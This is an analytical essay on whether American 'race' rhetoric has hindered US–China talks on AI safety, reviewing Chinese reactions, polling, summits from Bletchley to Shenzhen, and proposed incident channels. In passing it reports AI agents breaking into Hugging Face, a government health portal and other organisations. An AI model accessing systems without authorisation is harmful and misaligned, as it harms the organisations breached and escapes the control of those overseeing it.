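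In September 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk described anger among Chinese engineers. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, had written on his blog that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He compared the danger to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post spread widely, and most commenters on two popular Chinese platforms supported Liu. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist" or "barely human". Others dismissed Amodei's warnings about AI risks as alarmism.

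The last reaction matters most for safety, because if Chinese engineers think that Americans warn about AI only to hold China back, they may ignore a correct warning. ChinaTalk's writer thinks the Chinese who have the closest contact with American AI researchers are starting to believe that the Americans are motivated only by anti-Chinese ideology.

Liu's own worry was that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, and he preferred DeepSeek because it gives its models away. He also wrote that he kept working because other companies would carry on if he stopped. That pressure would exist even without hostile American rhetoric about China. Anthropic has also given Chinese engineers reasons to resent it by cutting off Chinese-owned companies and campaigning for chip controls.

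More careful wording might not have helped much. At a conference in Seoul that summer, ChinaTalk's writer told a Chinese attendee that Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI because he believes in democracy. The attendee, who had worked around AI for years, found this almost too simple to believe. According to the writer, political analysts in Beijing tend to look for a coordinated plot against China and miss how sincere Americans are and how much they disagree with one another.

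Censorship is another reason safety advocates may struggle in China. Lawfare reports that officials have removed articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools, and others about whether China is becoming an "AI island". Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, is one of the few prominent people to have challenged AI surveillance. In his post, Liu broke off a remark about communism because he was worried about the censors. The comments below the post came from people who chose to write on censored platforms, so they can't show what most Chinese engineers think.

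### The political cost of dialogue in Washington

Americans who talk to Chinese experts can face political attacks at home. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill about the existential threat from AI with two Chinese scientists. Transformer reported that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that Sanders was "walking right into it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent posted that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

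Calling the guests "officials" presented them as part of the party-state rather than as researchers. A critic could fairly have asked whether either scientist advised the Chinese government, or how freely he could disagree with it in public. Kelly's claim is less well supported. Sacks told Capelouto that Chinese state media were probably taking advantage of an argument Americans were already having about data centres. Capelouto also cited a Wired report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos portraying China as a technological threat.

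The attacks did not stop the panel, and Sanders is used to criticism from conservatives. But a junior congressional aide, or a scientist who depends on federal grants, might decide that meeting Chinese colleagues wasn't worth the trouble. The public rarely learns of such decisions. The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side, so his hostile post evidently didn't rule out dialogue.

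### What surveys and experiments show

If hostile framing turned voters against cooperation, politicians would have less room to negotiate. The closest test is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report from a research centre then at Oxford. All the American participants first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some were then randomly assigned a short news article:

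- In one, a senior National Security Council official said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- In another, Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- A third combined the warning about war with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard at cooperating with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

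The nationalist article had little effect on either answer. Only Musk's warning made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. Overall, participants weakly supported both policies and didn't treat them as alternatives. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05.

This counts against the idea that one nationalist message is enough to turn Americans against cooperation. But the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show the effect of the race story itself, only the effect of adding another message to it. Reading one short article is also very different from years of repetition, and GovAI did the research well before ChatGPT was released.

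More recent polls suggest that most Americans want both safety rules and for the United States to lead in AI. Only 22 per cent told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was not too or not at all important for the country to be the world leader in AI. Gallup found that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of both Republicans and independents wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The pollsters mentioned China to every respondent, so the poll doesn't show how many more would have preferred stricter rules if China hadn't been mentioned.

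Support for AI rules at home also doesn't imply support for an agreement with Beijing. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Public demand for international rules was therefore weakest in the US and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most.

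None of this research tests the part of the critics' argument that concerns China. Researchers could show Chinese engineers or officials different American statements about AI and ask whether they would support a joint safety project. Officials would be hard to recruit, and they might not answer honestly because of censorship.

### Chinese policy and American policy

Chinese leaders also respond directly to what the American government does. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which more aggressive American steps to slow Chinese AI lead China to look for ways to put pressure on the United States, possibly including in the Taiwan Strait.

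Summer 2025 is a useful case because American words and policy diverged. The White House put the slogan "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI plan, but it had also decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts. The Chinese government responded by summoning Nvidia to answer suspicions that the chips contained hidden tracking or shut-off functions, which the company denied. This response suggests that Beijing cared about more than access to chips. UTS (2025), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, predicted a stronger push for self-sufficiency. A month later, China's internet regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying another of Nvidia's weakened chips.

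Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said on television that the United States was not selling China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found this insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20 chip. This is perhaps the best evidence that an American's words changed Chinese AI policy, but the newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and the Chinese government already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Chinese leaders may also have reacted to the plan to make developers dependent on American technology as much as to the insult.

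### Does Beijing care about the words?

Hawks can reply that Beijing acts on its interests, and that American export controls matter to it far more than American speeches. Chinese complaints often support this argument. In an article published on 12 September 2026 and quoted by ChinaTalk, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "certain countries" of using blacklists, technology controls and closed models to restrict others. He objected mainly to those countries' actions. Zhang (2026) reported that in April Beijing protested sharply when American regulators tightened the rules for electronics-testing laboratories in China.

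DeepSeek's founder has also complained about bans on advanced chips. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted him as evidence that the bans work. His complaint can support either side, because the bans may both slow Chinese labs and make Chinese leaders less willing to cooperate.

If Beijing's mistrust comes mainly from the export controls, politer language would achieve little while they stayed in place, and Washington would have to decide whether they are worth that mistrust. Critics can still argue that words affect how Beijing interprets the controls. American officials justified them in October 2022 by citing weapons and surveillance. A Chinese official who has since read that America seeks "global dominance" in AI has less reason to believe that those are the only aims.

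Keeping quiet about a race could cause mistrust too. In *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, an online discussion among effective altruists, one participant urged people who don't understand China to avoid "loud and confident predictions that a race is the only way". Another replied that people who believe this should say so openly so that others can argue with them. This participant added that much of the pressure to race comes from the fear that rivals are hiding their plans. The first participant agreed that the advice wasn't a good general rule.

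## Has race rhetoric blocked US–China talks on AI?

Some critics say that once Washington has called AI a race with China, it can no longer talk to Beijing about safety. This claim can be tested against the record of talks since 2023, although it is harder to tell from that record why the talks have achieved so little.

### From Bletchley to Lima

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited China over the objections of some British politicians, including the former prime minister Liz Truss. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It did not commit them to any specific action. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies to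 test new models for safety.

On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks devoted to AI. Tarun Chhabra, one of the officials behind the chip controls, helped lead the American delegation, so supporting the controls did not stop him from talking to China. According to Chinese state radio, relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the two sides discussed AI's risks and global governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before President Biden left office. But in 2024 each country also co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly.

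In Lima that November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022 and had urged China and Russia to follow. The promise required little of either president, since neither wanted to hand such a decision to a machine, and it included no means of checking compliance. It was still the first limit on the use of AI that the two countries' leaders had stated together.

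### A gap of eighteen months

The two governments announced no further agreement on AI until May 2026. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that the United States refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned the audience there against partnerships with authoritarian governments. In July, the White House published its plan for winning the AI race. Three days later, China published a plan for global AI governance and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

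This gap is the best evidence that race rhetoric hinders talks, but other things changed in the same months. The two countries fought a trade war, each imposing tariffs of more than 100 per cent on the other. The new American administration also disliked AI regulation in general. It refused to sign the Paris declaration even though close allies such as France and Japan signed, so hostility to China can't fully explain the refusal.

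### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* (2026) reports that the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American technology, and that Beijing had blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two "AI superpowers" would draw up a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

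The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng then discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry counted this as the first round of the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), but the US government described the talks planned for November as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Measuring cooperation by the number of meetings therefore gives different results depending on which government's count is used.

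Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Recent breaches were a reason to want the channel. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said that one had breached a government health data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if American agents entered sensitive Chinese systems in the same way, it was unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that China was not under attack.

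The White House gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, as the Greek technology publication InfoCom noted.

Trump kept talking about winning throughout, even though he was willing to discuss accidents with Beijing. On the day the two governments announced the agreement, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year. He was unwilling to share technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

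The third summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Treasury helped to write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, while its head, Bessent, was leading the AI dialogue. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi still told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

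Bessent announced the most specific result on television the next day, saying both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.) The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems.

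If Bessent's account is right, the agreement covers far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons but is vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation and leave the individual strikes to software. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Beijing has not publicly confirmed the agreement, so the only evidence for it is Bessent's description of a private conversation.

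### What the next round could discuss

UDN reported that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November 2026. Bessent had said earlier that month that he expected them to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed more detailed topics in a commentary. In the version on Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial site, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposes that the governments first agree on what counts as a serious risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one of them fails to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that the two sides had very little time in September, so they left specific issues for November. Lack of time is a more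 ordinary explanation than hostility for an agreement with little detail, though this account comes from an unnamed source in state-linked media.

In an opinion article for the Chinese business publication Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules could prevent some incidents, whereas a channel only helps the governments respond to them.

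Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even the incident channel would first require each government to set up a system that makes its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He suggested that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country might qualify. Kyle Chan gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Without such rules, an American official might learn of a Chinese accident from the news and have no Chinese counterpart with the facts or permission to discuss them.

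### Talks outside government

Scientists have agreed on much more detailed proposals than officials have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together leading researchers from China and the West, including the Canadian Yoshua Bengio and China's Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, such as bans on helping people build weapons of mass destruction and on systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025, the month the White House published its race plan, and asked governments to set red lines that outsiders could verify.

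The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that three AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Canada's Cohere, had also held private talks on AI safety with Chinese experts in Geneva the previous year. Anthropic took part before its chief executive became one of the best-known supporters of keeping chips from China.

These contacts show that experts from rival countries can agree about dangers, but not that governments will, because most participants in the scientists' dialogues were already worried about catastrophic risk. No company has to obey their red lines.

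Ordinary research collaboration is much larger. Stanford's AI Index Report for 2023 found that American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together from 2010 to 2021 than researchers from any other pair of countries. The annual number roughly quadrupled, but it grew by only 2.1 per cent in 2021, the slowest growth since 2010. The slowdown has several possible causes, since the China Initiative and the pandemic were both under way in the final years. The figures also cover all AI research, and safety is a small part of that.

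### Which safety research can rivals share?

A method for making AI safer can also make it more useful to an army. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) therefore examines different kinds of safety research separately, with the US and China as its case study. It considers whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. It concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be the most suitable for cooperation.

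Verification researchers look for ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it, without exposing the system itself. Their progress does not make anyone's model more capable. The US and China also have a reason to do this work jointly, because neither government would trust an inspection device that the other had designed alone.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for reporting an incident or deciding when a test result is alarming enough to stop. Two laboratories can follow the same protocol without showing each other their models, much as two airlines can use the same emergency checklist.

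Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to share. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers have to get the best possible answers out of it, and a rival could use the same techniques to get better answers from its own model. The questions may contain dangerous knowledge, and the results would reveal a model's strengths and weaknesses. One side could also hide a back door in joint software.

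The incident channel is a shared protocol, so the governments started with one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues favour. Bessent's plan to exchange good practice for testing could be just as safe if officials compare procedures, but riskier if they exchange the tests themselves. The topics he has announced don't include verification research, although any agreement to limit AI would depend on it.

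### Is China serious about safety?

Sceptics can point out that China has conceded nothing in any of these talks. It signed general statements at Bletchley and Lima, and it used a meeting on risk at Geneva to complain about American restrictions. Its rules for generative AI are largely about political content, and few of its leading labs have published safety tests. China also dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings while Bessent was preparing the dialogue.

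Sceptics also have evidence from earlier promises and crisis lines. In 2015 Xi promised not to support hacking for commercial gain, and American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI incidents would be useless if Beijing refused to answer during an emergency.

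The best-known reply comes from Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. Its head, Brian Tse, wrote in Time magazine in August 2025 that the number of Chinese technical papers on the safety of the most advanced AI had more than doubled in a year. He added that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined. In July 2025, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing severe risks, including loss of control and biological weapons.

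Concordia promotes international cooperation and works in a country where it can't freely criticise the government, so it has reasons to present Chinese efforts favourably. But anyone can count published papers and standards, and these refute the claim that nobody in China takes the problem seriously. They are much weaker evidence of what a Chinese lab would do if safety cost it money. A better test would be whether Chinese companies hold back valuable models they consider dangerous, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos from public release for fear that hackers would use it.

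The United States has not given up much either. It also signed general statements, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. If a lack of concessions proves that a government isn't serious, then neither government is serious.

### Other reasons for thin results

Export controls are the obstacle that Chinese officials mention most directly. They brought up American restrictions at Geneva, and on 13 November 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi objected to an overly broad idea of security in relations between the two countries (Minh Phương, 2026, *Trung Quốc*). But Beijing did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting three days after the new rules, though they gave it a good excuse, which suggests that the controls had not made talks impossible. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thinks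 China is staying close to Trump partly to stop further controls. The controls may therefore have made China keener to keep meeting but also resentful about what it was getting.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that discussing chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere for talks on AI. The governments seem to have done something similar. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips.

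Disputes over Taiwan have stopped related talks. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. It had also broken off climate and military talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited the island. In both cases, China was responding to an American action, not to the way Americans described the competition. A similar dispute could end the AI dialogue even if American officials never mentioned a race.

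The two governments also disagree about how AI should be governed. China wants the United Nations to have the central role, whereas the Trump administration prefers direct deals and rejects global regulation. They can agree on a hotline between their capitals without settling this disagreement, but not on an international body with power over companies.

Verification would be difficult even between friendly countries. Satellites can't show whether a person or a program chose a target, and neither the US nor the Chinese military will let the other watch its officers at work. When governments can't check each other's promises, they tend to make vague ones or ones they would have kept anyway.

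Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the competition itself limits the talks. He told a panel that the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is not so far behind the United States that it has stopped believing it can catch up. If he is right, a more courteous American president would have achieved little more.

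### Foreclosed, delayed or narrowed?

Hawkish rhetoric has not prevented talks. Official contact was most active in 2026, under a president who constantly talked about the US being ahead of China. Biden's officials generally used milder language about AI, and they produced one meeting without a joint statement and one sentence on nuclear weapons. Cold War leaders also reached agreements with rivals they denounced. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it in 1987 that abolished a class of missiles.

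Believing that the United States is winning may even make talks easier. Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. Hawks find it harder to accuse a confident president of weakness, and he has less reason to fear that talks will let China overtake the United States. This advantage would disappear if the United States lost its lead, and either way Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

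Race rhetoric may have delayed US–China talks on AI, even though talks increased in 2026. By then, AI agents had begun breaking into real organisations, and models such as Mythos had made both governments more afraid of cyberattacks. These dangers could have led officials to talk despite the rhetoric. The gap between late 2024 and May 2026 can therefore reasonably be called a delay, but the trade war and the change of administration could also explain it.

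US–China talks on AI have been narrow. The governments have discussed accidents, testing practices and human control of weapons, but Trump has ruled out sharing technology or slowing down, citing the American lead. A president who sees AI as a race to win will naturally regard many kinds of cooperation as helping China. But McGuire expects the competition to produce the same narrow agenda whatever either side calls it. The talks so far don't show how much of the effect comes from the word "race" and how much from the rivalry itself, because there has been no period of the rivalry in which American leaders stopped using the word.
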